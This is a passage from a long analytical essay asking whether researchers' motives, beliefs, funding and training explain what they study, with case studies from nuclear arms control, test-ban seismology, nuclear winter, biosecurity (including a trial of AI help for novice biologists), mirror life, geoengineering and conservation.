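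In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) called these strategists an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share values, causal beliefs and tests of what counts as knowledge. Since nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. Adler argued that the American experts who supplied those theories played a key role in creating the international practice of arms control. He also described the community as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Its members could work on the same problem without all having the same reasons for wanting arms control.

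The weapons designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took the belief in deterrence further. If better warheads make war less likely, designing them helps keep people safe. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war, according to MIT News. Then he debated a Livermore scientist who sincerely thought his work was important and honourable. Gusterson was so impressed that he moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the designers.

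Gusterson found that people with very different beliefs were designing nuclear bombs. Many were Christians and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to the publisher's summary of his book *Nuclear Rites*. Gusterson told *Guernica* that most were quite sure nobody would ever use the weapons. But some believed that their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

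Gusterson's evidence also suggests that people often took jobs at the laboratory before they came to believe in deterrence. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, he wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". The same page quotes a former administrator who had the impression that most employees came because they needed work and the pay was good. He had left to join the anti-nuclear movement, so he was not a neutral source. According to a review of the book in MIT Technology Review, test explosions strengthened the scientists' confidence because each success made nuclear weapons seem controllable. However, Gusterson did not measure anyone's views before they arrived, and people who already trusted deterrence were presumably more likely to apply.

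### How test-ban money changed seismology

A ban on underground tests would be worth little if nobody could detect cheating. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, but it pushes outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault. Seismologists try to tell the two apart by the seismic waves each produces.

In the late 1950s American and Soviet scientists met to work out how well a network of instruments could tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found that they disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theories and the handling of data. They had similar training and looked at the same kind of evidence, so their governments' positions are the obvious explanation. The scientists could have disagreed this way without anyone being dishonest. If a network can't identify 50 events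 a year as either earthquakes or bombs, a government that fears cheating will want inspectors to visit the sites, while one that fears spies will call the network good enough.

The United States then began to spend heavily on detection. According to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, its policy was to sign a test ban only if an effective control system policed it. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency managed the Vela Uniform research programme, which turned seismology from a small academic discipline into a much larger one. It also paid for standard seismographs around the world. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the first went into service in 1961, and the American team had installed 52 by the following year. The Americans presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology and did not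 disclose its full surveillance purpose. Seismologists abroad could therefore contribute to a military programme for reasons unconnected with nuclear weapons.

The medical researchers described earlier needed a large increase in funding to move even a moderate distance from their usual subjects. Seismologists hardly had to change subjects, because the instruments that recorded bombs also recorded earthquakes, and the new data helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, one seismologist said that he had started with natural earthquakes and "gradually got involved" in monitoring tests. He later took part in at least five congressional hearings, and remembered resistance from people at the agency that had managed Vela. The agency's funding had made test detection a major problem in his field, but it had not made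 him agree with the agency on the answer.

### Nuclear winter and its critics

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated that smoke from burning cities, along with dust from the explosions, could block most of the sunlight over much of the world. A war of several thousand megatons might cause a "nuclear winter", with temperatures on land falling to between −15 and −25°C.

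The researchers had professional reasons to be interested. Members of the group had studied dust storms on Mars and the effects of volcanoes and asteroid impacts, and in 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks had drawn attention to smoke from nuclear fires. Sagan also had a political purpose. He described the findings in *Parade*, a mass-market magazine, several weeks before they appeared in *Science*, and he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals below the level that might cause a nuclear winter.

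The theory of nuclear winter created problems for several of the other agendas. A fallout shelter is little use against years of failed harvests, and a country that struck first might ruin its own climate even if nobody fired back. People therefore had political reasons to welcome the theory or to reject it, and critics such as Russell Seitz treated it as disarmament propaganda. The novelist Michael Crichton made a similar case in a 2003 lecture, which Physicians for Civil Defense later cited as evidence that the theory "was debunked and discredited long ago".

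The early publicity is good evidence of what Sagan wanted, but not of how smoke behaves. The paper did have a serious scientific weakness, because its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds, seasons and the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider corrected the estimate with a three-dimensional model, and they did not need to know anyone's politics to do so. They got much milder cooling, which people began to call a "nuclear autumn".

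Interest and research funding then fell, according to *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, defensehub's summary of a 2024 Johns Hopkins study. When research picked up again in the 2000s, much of it concerned smaller wars. Miller describes a 2012 report by an international physicians' group that Lown had co-founded. The report drew on simulations of a war between India and Pakistan that put nearly 7 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and estimated that crop failures could threaten more than two billion people with famine. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found that much less soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. Critics replied that the researchers had simulated an area with too little to burn. A later study at Livermore found that the amount of fuel made a great difference.

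The disagreement is easier to understand as a multiplication:

soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × soot per unit of fuel × share that rises high enough

If each of the four factors could be half or double its best estimate, their product could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best estimate to 16 times as much. Researchers can therefore reach very different answers through a series of individually reasonable choices. This leaves plenty of room for motives to influence the answers and makes that influence very hard to detect.

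Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress asked for an independent review in 2021 and that scientists remain divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and recommended that government agencies support systematic comparisons between models. These findings don't debunk the theory, but they don't confirm the most severe estimates either.

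The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, paid for the review. At the launch, the organisers called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible for most planning, but a longtermist would care most about the extreme cases.

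A second review is under way with very different sponsors. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. UNA-UK reports that 144 countries voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. One of the panel's 21 experts is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the first meeting, in September 2025, he told The Japan Times and other reporters that he hoped to influence the nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". His claim goes well beyond the physicians' estimate of two billion people at risk, and he made it before the panel had done its work.

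The UN panel will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its remit includes radiation and public health, whereas the National Academies' review left out fallout, so the sponsors have already affected which questions the experts answer. The two reviews will overlap on smoke and climate. If they draw different conclusions from the same studies, the experts' aims or their sponsors would be a plausible reason.

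### Motive, belief and money

Fear of nuclear war brought Lown into the field and probably brought many parents to the tooth survey, but it explains much less about what people did once they were involved. Szilard and Wigner chose different problems even though they shared a background, a profession and a fear. Motives also varied widely among the people at Livermore who chose the same problem.

Beliefs about what would prevent a war explain more of the differences. People who thought deterrence would fail but governments could agree had reason to work on international control. People who doubted both deterrence and agreement had reason to build shelters. Those who thought deterrence could work with some help tried to stabilise it or designed weapons for it. The tooth survey fits this pattern less well, because its organisers were measuring the harm from tests, which did not require a theory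 of how wars begin.

Funding mattered most where the work was expensive. Livermore and the worldwide network of seismographs could not have existed without government money, whatever anyone believed. Funding explains little about the Franck Report or the Boston papers, which needed hardly any money, and the tooth survey and the seismologist at the hearings show that researchers could disappoint their funders. Where funding didn't determine which problem people worked on, their expertise often did, since doctors estimated casualties and seismologists studied waves in the ground.

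The main doubt about explaining the work by belief is that beliefs have causes too. A designer who joined Livermore for the salary and later came to trust deterrence would have given Gusterson the same explanation as one who joined because of that trust. In the first case, a career motive and an employer produced the belief, and the belief only seems to explain the work. Szilard and Wigner are better evidence that belief shapes the work, because they started in the same laboratory and neither needed a job in arms control or civil defence to make a living.

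## Did the biosecurity agenda change when different people entered the field?

Biosecurity has drawn on a wider range of people than the small circle of physicists that included Szilard and Wigner, and they arrived at different times. Arms controllers came in the 1960s, security officials after 2001, then public health researchers concerned with natural outbreaks, and from the mid-2010s people who wanted, for impartial reasons, to prevent the worst catastrophes. The field's priorities changed each time. But new money or a new shock usually came with the newcomers, so the timing alone doesn't show that their motives caused the changes.

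### The treaty and the anthrax letters

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963 as a government consultant. He came to think that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. President Nixon gave up the offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Meselson's argument appealed to American interests, so it is weak evidence of whether he feared for himself, his country or everyone.

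The arms controllers saw governments with weapons laboratories as the main threat and a treaty as the main remedy. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a report for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify that states comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees. Some researchers still concentrate on governments. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) look for ways to discourage states from wanting biological weapons.

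The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and turned attention to attackers whom no treaty would bind. The American government decided to fund drugs, vaccines and tests for the pathogens that terrorists seemed most likely to use. In 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, received about $1.5 billion in new money. The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to critics.

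| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Rest of budget | Biodefence research grants | Other research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (expected) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

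### A protest from microbiologists

The critics were 758 scientists who had received NIH grants for research on bacteria and fungi, or had helped to award them. *Science* published their open letter to the NIH's director in March 2005. Down To Earth reported that they made up more than half of all researchers on bacterial and fungal pathogens. According to UCSF (2005), the letter cited a 41% fall since 2001 in grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefence, the harmless species biologists study to learn how bacteria function. Grants for disease-causing microbes that are not potential weapons had fallen by 27%. Research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had grown fifteenfold, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

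The institute found faults in these figures. The letter compared the five years from 1996 to 2000 with a later period of only four years and four months, so a field that won grants at a constant rate would seem to shrink by 13%. Correcting for this reduces the 41% fall to about 32%. The letter's count also covered only four of the panels that reviewed grants on how bacteria work, while the total number of such panels grew from 21 to 30. Some of the missing grants may have gone through other panels.

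NIAID also argued that biodefence had taken no money from other research, because without it the NIH would have received $1.5 billion less. NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence rose by more than half between 2000 and 2005. But that budget included HIV, immunology and allergy, so the institute and its critics could both be right if the total rose while basic research on bacteria shrank.

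Biodefence could have drawn scientists away from other subjects even if it took no money from them. In 2004 the institute funded 316 biodefence applications, or 25.9% of those it received, and 845 other applications, or 23.5%. These figures imply about 1,220 biodefence applications and 3,600 others. Biodefence therefore attracted about a quarter of applications in 2004, having made up 3% of the institute's research grants in 2001. One would expect similar success rates if scientists moved to the less crowded subject, as Kitcher's credit-seekers do.

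Nobody asked these scientists why they applied. The people who protested had lived through the same attacks, so fear alone does not explain who entered the field. The protesters also had careers to protect, and in their letter they asked for money for the kind of work they did. They also argued that tuberculosis and drug-resistant pneumonia mattered more to public health than rare weapon agents. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists later joined the criticism.

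### How natural disease became a security problem

*The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* describes an older division of labour, in which public health dealt with natural outbreaks, laboratory safety with accidents and disarmament with deliberate attacks. Biodefence funding soon blurred these divisions. By 2005, NIAID was using that money for research on more than 50 organisms, including the SARS coronavirus, influenza and several common causes of food poisoning. Its spending on *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, rose by 560% between 2000 and 2004. Tuberculosis, which the protesters had named as a neglected priority, also received some biodefence money.

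Grant labels are therefore a poor guide to the agenda. Research on food poisoning could be classed as biodefence without any change to the experiments, and researchers who wanted biodefence money had reason to mention a weapon agent in their applications. The institute itself pointed out that more grants mentioned "plague" in their summaries than funded research on the disease.

Ten years later the overlap had become official policy. *Reassessing Biological Threats*, an article from 2015, describes natural outbreaks as a major target of the American biodefence community, although they fall outside the traditional boundaries of bioterrorism. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had just given public health agencies a much larger part in security planning. The CDC, the American public health agency, made more than 3,500 staff deployments in response, according to *Global Health Security*. That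 article's list of priorities, written from a public health point of view, includes catastrophic pandemics, regional outbreaks and the deliberate use of altered pathogens. It is hard to say whether security officials had adopted public health aims or public health researchers had learned to describe their work as security.

### The worst catastrophes

From the mid-2010s the field also attracted people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to the movement, became a major funder of both biosecurity and AI safety. It supported the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which in 2017 proposed a definition of "global catastrophic biological risks". *For the Good of the Globe* quotes the core of that definition, an event leading to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread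 disaster" that governments and private companies together cannot control.

That definition sets no number of deaths. Lewis, who writes as a longtermist for 80,000 Hours, uses a rough threshold of 10% of humanity, because he thinks smaller disasters are unlikely to threaten civilisation. In one worst-case model, drug-resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years, but Lewis excludes them because humanity survived most of its history without antibiotics. *For the Good of the Globe*, by contrast, lists extreme drug resistance as a possible global catastrophic risk. COVID-19 killed around 15 million people in its first two years, about 0.2% of the world's population, which is also far below Lewis's threshold.

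A survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford shows how the threshold can change the main threat. Participants gave these median estimates of the chance of a pandemic of each size before 2100:

| Deaths in a single pandemic | Natural | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 0.05% | 2% |

A health official who accepted all the survey's estimates and aimed to prevent a million deaths would worry more about natural pandemics. A longtermist who accepted the same estimates would worry more about engineered pandemics, which respondents considered 40 times as likely as natural ones to cause extinction. They would disagree about the main threat only because their aims differ. The estimates deserve little trust, because the survey was informal and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them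 than most experts are.

*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar split among 44 experts from 11 countries, interviewed in 2017. Asked for examples of a global biological catastrophe, most named natural pandemics such as the Black Death or the influenza of 1918. Those who named engineered pathogens thought them more likely than natural ones to cause a permanent loss, since no natural pandemic had ever stopped humanity from recovering. The experts who warned about engineering were those familiar with biotechnology, so training may explain the split just as well as motive does.

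### What the cost-effectiveness estimate measures

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to work out whether preventing extinction is good value for money. Their formula is:

cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the number of disasters expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and keeping them there for a century. They assume this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the attack to defeat medicine.

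L is the number that matters most. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would cost roughly 10¹⁶ life-years. With the survey's 2% risk from engineered pandemics, the result is:

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125

By the same method, preventing attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the risk of extinction in two more cautious ways, one based on the chance of laboratory accidents and one on the sizes of past wars and terrorist attacks. The resulting costs were still very low, at $18 to $1,600 per life-year.

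The answer changes if future people count for little. With benefits discounted by 5% a year, a year of healthy life costs between $1,300 and $52,000 using the survey's figures, but between $190,000 and $16 million using the more cautious figures from the other two methods. Rich countries usually consider anything below $100,000 reasonable. So a government with a short horizon should pay for this only if it trusts an informal survey more than the other two methods, while a longtermist should pay for it in every case.

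The calculation gives longtermists a reason to spend more on biosecurity, but it doesn't show that they should fund specialised work. The $250 billion would pay for ordinary public health, with better clinics, laboratories and disease surveillance, and would reduce large and small risks together. To justify specialised work, longtermists would need evidence that it would cut the risk of extinction by more than 1% for the same money.

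### How much does skill protect us?

Biosecurity researchers also disagree about who could carry out an attack. Much laboratory work depends on what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who have studied past weapons programmes, argue that the need for this skill, and for stable teams to pass it on, limited even well-funded governments. If they are right, published information and cheap equipment are less dangerous than they seem, and it makes sense to watch states and large organisations.

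Others expect technology to remove the limit. In 2008, a US government commission predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate the forecast, and no biological attack on that scale followed. Lewis takes a position between the two camps, expecting the danger to come first from highly capable attackers, mainly states, and to spread to less capable ones as the technology gets easier to use.

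A person's motive can affect how much evidence they need before acting on either view. Someone who wants to prevent attacks likely in the next decade could reasonably follow the historical record, while a longtermist might work on the problem even if the sceptics are probably right.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this dispute directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves laboratory tasks that served as harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other half could use only the internet.

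Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40% of people with AI and 19% of those without it would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The people with AI still got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

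The low success rates support the view that skill is a serious obstacle, but one result is evidence against it. Growing human cells in a dish takes careful technique that students usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 69% of those with AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some tacit knowledge may be easy to pick up from a video.

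The trial can't settle how dangerous today's AI is, because the models used date from mid-2025 and later ones are much more capable. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real attacker. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on catastrophic biological risks. The companies may have hoped for a small effect, and Sentinel Bio may have been readier to believe in a large one. Hong and colleagues limited the scope for such bias by registering the main outcome in advance and judging samples without knowing which group they came from.

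### Would public health have chosen the same work?

Three kinds of work are prominent in plans for the worst case. Better protective equipment would let essential workers keep food, water and electricity running during a severe pandemic. Air disinfection, with filters or ultraviolet light, would remove germs of any kind from indoor air. Broad genetic monitoring would sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, so it could reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the general case for tools like these, which is that a vaccine or test for one known disease may be useless against a new one.

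All of this would make sense to a public health official, because cleaner air also prevents influenza and broad monitoring can find natural outbreaks. Many of the experts whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed thought that preparing for routine outbreaks would build the capabilities needed in a catastrophe. A minority disagreed, and one compared this approach to preparing for a rainy day in Florida when a major hurricane was coming.

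The difference is clearest in how people would rank the projects. Suppose air disinfection would prevent 2,000 ordinary deaths a year and cut deaths in a catastrophic pandemic by 1%. A stockpile of high-grade masks at the same cost would prevent no deaths in ordinary years but cut deaths in the pandemic by 3%. If a pandemic that would kill 800 million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the masks save an average of 24,000 lives a year and air disinfection saves 10,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, the masks save 2,400 and air disinfection saves 2,800.

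At the lower chance, an official who counts only present lives should choose air disinfection, while a longtermist who gives deaths in the catastrophe just 30% more weight, because of the threat to future generations, should choose the masks. Motive can therefore determine which project someone chooses when the two are close in value. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and disagreement that large can easily matter more than whose lives people count.

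Lewis expects the newcomers' motives to matter mainly in jobs that involve deciding what is important. He writes that a vaccine researcher from effective altruism is "reasonably replaceable" by another competent researcher, but someone who allocates a science budget is much harder to replace. He mostly wants newcomers to steer the existing field towards the worst risks instead of building a separate one.

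80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes work aimed specifically at catastrophic risks as fairly uncommon in biosecurity and as receiving a small share of health security funding. That is some evidence that the newcomers supported work existing funders would have neglected. However, they brought money as well as a motive. A scientist who accepts a grant for broad genetic monitoring may want to save humanity or may just need to fund a laboratory. The agenda changes either way, so the funder's motive matters most in that case.

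### Mirror life

In one recent case, scientists argued against a goal that some of them had pursued. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but some researchers had begun early work towards it, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make long-lasting medicines. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

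In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them. They could not rule out lethal infections across many species, including humans. Some of the 38 had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that there was a major risk.

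By their own account, the researchers changed their beliefs before they changed their agenda. Their motives need not have changed, since a person can be curious about mirror bacteria and also want to avoid a fatal infection. Newcomers may still have helped raise the question of whether the bacteria would be dangerous. A few people had pointed out dangers before, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly until synthetic biologists worked with immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists.

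The warning had quick effects. Some of its authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped to organise further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. It also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop, whose proceedings appeared as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

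By mid-2026 mirror life had become a policy subject of its own. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommended working openly with China, on the grounds that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) covered how experts should explain the danger. Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote it, had also signed the original warning.

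A conventional public health agency would have had little reason to start this work, because mirror bacteria have never made anyone ill and are probably at least ten years away. Scientists also found it easier to give up mirror bacteria because they were still so far off. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making most mirror molecules for medicine and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue, so the signers could keep much of their current work. They would find it harder to show the same restraint if the synthetic-cell research that many of them still do turned out to be the danger.

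## Do environmental scientists' values and personal stakes predict what they study?

Climate change will harm some countries far more than others, so researchers can compare experts who study the same danger but have different stakes in it. The closest thing to a direct test concerns solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. Spraying would be fast and fairly cheap, but it might damage the ozone layer and change rainfall, and stopping it suddenly would put great stress on the climate.

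### Damage at home and damage to the world

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*, surveyed 723 people involved in international climate policy. They came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). About 70% were delegates to the UN climate negotiations, and the rest were scientists who had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

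Respondents said how they expected climate change to affect living conditions up to 2100, both worldwide and in their home country. They also said whether the climate negotiations should cover geoengineering, whether more money should go into its research and development, and whether they would favour using it on a large scale if it became too late to avoid a catastrophe by conventional means.

The question about research funding comes closest to measuring views on the technical agenda. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 64% of the negotiators supported more investment to a moderate or high degree, compared with 31% of the IPCC scientists. The table shows how support changed, in percentage points, when respondents expected "very negative" effects. The figures allow for differences in age, gender, training, employer and confidence in current climate policy.

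| Group | Very negative effects expected at home | Very negative effects expected worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +25 | −19 |
| Negotiators | +27 | −21 |
| IPCC scientists | +21 | −14 |

The two effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel out, so someone who expects terrible damage both at home and worldwide is only about 6 points more likely to want this research than someone who expects neither. The last figure for the scientists is uncertain because it is based on only 129 people.

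The negative effect surprised the two researchers. In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recalls expecting the people most worried about the climate and most disillusioned with efforts to cut emissions to be the most open to geoengineering, but the data showed the reverse. The researchers found the pattern they had predicted only when they looked at expected damage in people's home countries, so this second result deserves a little less confidence than if they had planned the comparison from the start.

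However, a separate measure links personal stakes to support for geoengineering research. People who like geoengineering might exaggerate the damage they expect at home, so Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also used another team's projections of how much national income each country would lose by 2100. Respondents from a country projected to lose half its income were about 18 percentage points more likely to want more research than those from a country projected to lose nothing. Part of this gap reflects poverty, since hot countries tend to be poor and people from poor countries were more favourable anyway. After adjusting for current income, the gap is about 12 points.

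The motive behind the home effect is less clear. In their abstract, Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger describe respondents with more to lose at home as "more personally affected". But the average respondent was 48, and much of the damage before 2100 will come after their death, so the effect probably reflects concern for children and compatriots as well as fear for oneself. Negotiators may also have been giving their government's view, since 58% of them worked for a national government. This can't fully explain the effect, which was nearly as large among the IPCC scientists, only 11% of whom worked for one.

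The global effect is harder to explain. People may trust their own government to manage a risky technology but not trust the world as a whole. If so, the gap between the two effects should be larger in well-governed countries, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Perhaps people who think the climate is fragile also expect interference with it to go badly. The most alarmed experts would then be acting on a belief about the technology, and their opposition would show little about whose welfare they care about.

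### Supporting research and doing it

Cherry and colleagues (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, put similar questions to 871 delegates who had attended the climate conferences in 2021 or 2022. More research funding was supported by 54% of official country delegates but only 36% of observers, most of whom came from richer countries. Among respondents from the Global South, 58% supported it, which fits the earlier result, since these countries expect to suffer most. However, the researchers did not ask respondents what damage they expected, and those from the Global South were also more optimistic about politics. About 34% of them thought the world would manage the technology effectively, compared with 11% from the Global North. Only 4.4% of those invited took part, so the sample may lean towards people with strong opinions.

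Support also varied with training. In the same survey, engineers supported geoengineering most strongly, while natural and social scientists were far less keen. In the 2019 data, a degree in natural science made little difference to support for research but lowered support for emergency use by about 12 points.

Experts can support research on a technology without supporting its use. In *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering*, Kravitz, Yoder and colleagues (2026) report interviews from 2021 with 63 climate experts in India and the United States. Most wanted more research on solar geoengineering, but only 3% supported using it and 35% opposed its use. By comparison, 44% supported removing carbon dioxide from the air.

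The wording of a question can also change the answer a great deal. In the 2019 study, 52% of the IPCC scientists who gave an opinion favoured large-scale use of geoengineering to avert a catastrophe. *New Scientist* later asked IPCC contributors whether the world should consider geoengineering if warming was certain to exceed 2°C. Of the 120 who replied, 21% agreed and 64% disagreed, according to SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM*. The first question described a disaster that nothing else could prevent, while the second described a missed target, so the lower figure doesn't show that scientists had changed their minds.

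None of these answers shows what the respondents study. A glaciologist may want governments to fund geoengineering research without doing any, and someone who thinks geoengineering is dangerous may study it to document the dangers. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour?*, came closer to the question by comparing experts on reflecting sunlight with other climate experts. The two groups judged the risks and benefits of spraying particles much alike, whereas specialists drawn to the topic by enthusiasm for the technology should have seen more benefit or less risk. Both groups put cutting emissions first, and the specialists didn't want to spend any less on it than the others did.

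This is limited evidence against a simple link between values and topic. The specialists answered after they had begun to study the subject, so some may have started out enthusiastic and become less so as they learned more. Two people who agree about a technology's risks can also study it for different reasons, one to protect a vulnerable country and the other because the chemistry is interesting.

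### Conservation and its values

Conservation scientists have been unusually open about their values. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé set out the principles of a new field, conservation biology, and included a list of ethical commitments. He held that the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are good, and that living things have value whether or not they are useful to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* notes that many people have compared the field to medicine, which is also based on an ethical aim.

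These commitments came with a lower standard of evidence. Soulé (1985) called conservation biology a "crisis discipline", related to ecology as surgery is to physiology, in which "one must act before knowing all the facts". If a researcher waits 20 years to be sure that a species is declining, the species may be gone. Anyone who accepts this will settle for weaker evidence than an ecologist who has no stake in whether the species survives.

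Kareiva and Marvier (2012) instead proposed that conservation work with companies, pay more attention to human rights, and pursue strategies that do as much as possible for both people and biodiversity. Other conservationists often took this as putting people first. But Kareiva and Marvier wrote that if human health and safety were the only goal, they would probably call the field environmental science. They agreed with Soulé that conservation was still a crisis discipline, but stressed that it should rest on evidence.

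The two positions lead to partly different research. Suppose a charity can protect one of two forests. Forest A has 12 species that live nowhere else and almost no people nearby. Forest B has 4 such species and filters the drinking water of 50,000 people. Soulé's principles favour A, and the research needed to choose it is mainly biological, such as how many animals of each species are left and how small a population can get before inbreeding or bad luck wipes it out. Kareiva and Marvier's aim might favour B. They would need the same biological facts, but they would also need economists and household surveys to find out how much the forest improves the water and whether a reserve would cost local people their income.

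Soulé's questions fit his training well, since he had already written a book on conservation and evolution with the geneticist Otto Frankel. Training explains Kareiva and Marvier's position less well, because both were ecologists but wanted a field that relied on the social sciences as much as the natural sciences.

Arguments in journals can make a field look more divided than it is. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, analysed a survey of 9,264 conservationists. They scored each person's support for putting people at the centre of conservation, for a science-led approach that values nature for its own sake, and for working with markets and business. The scores on these three scales spread out rather than forming two clusters, as they should have if there were two camps, and many core ideas had wide support.

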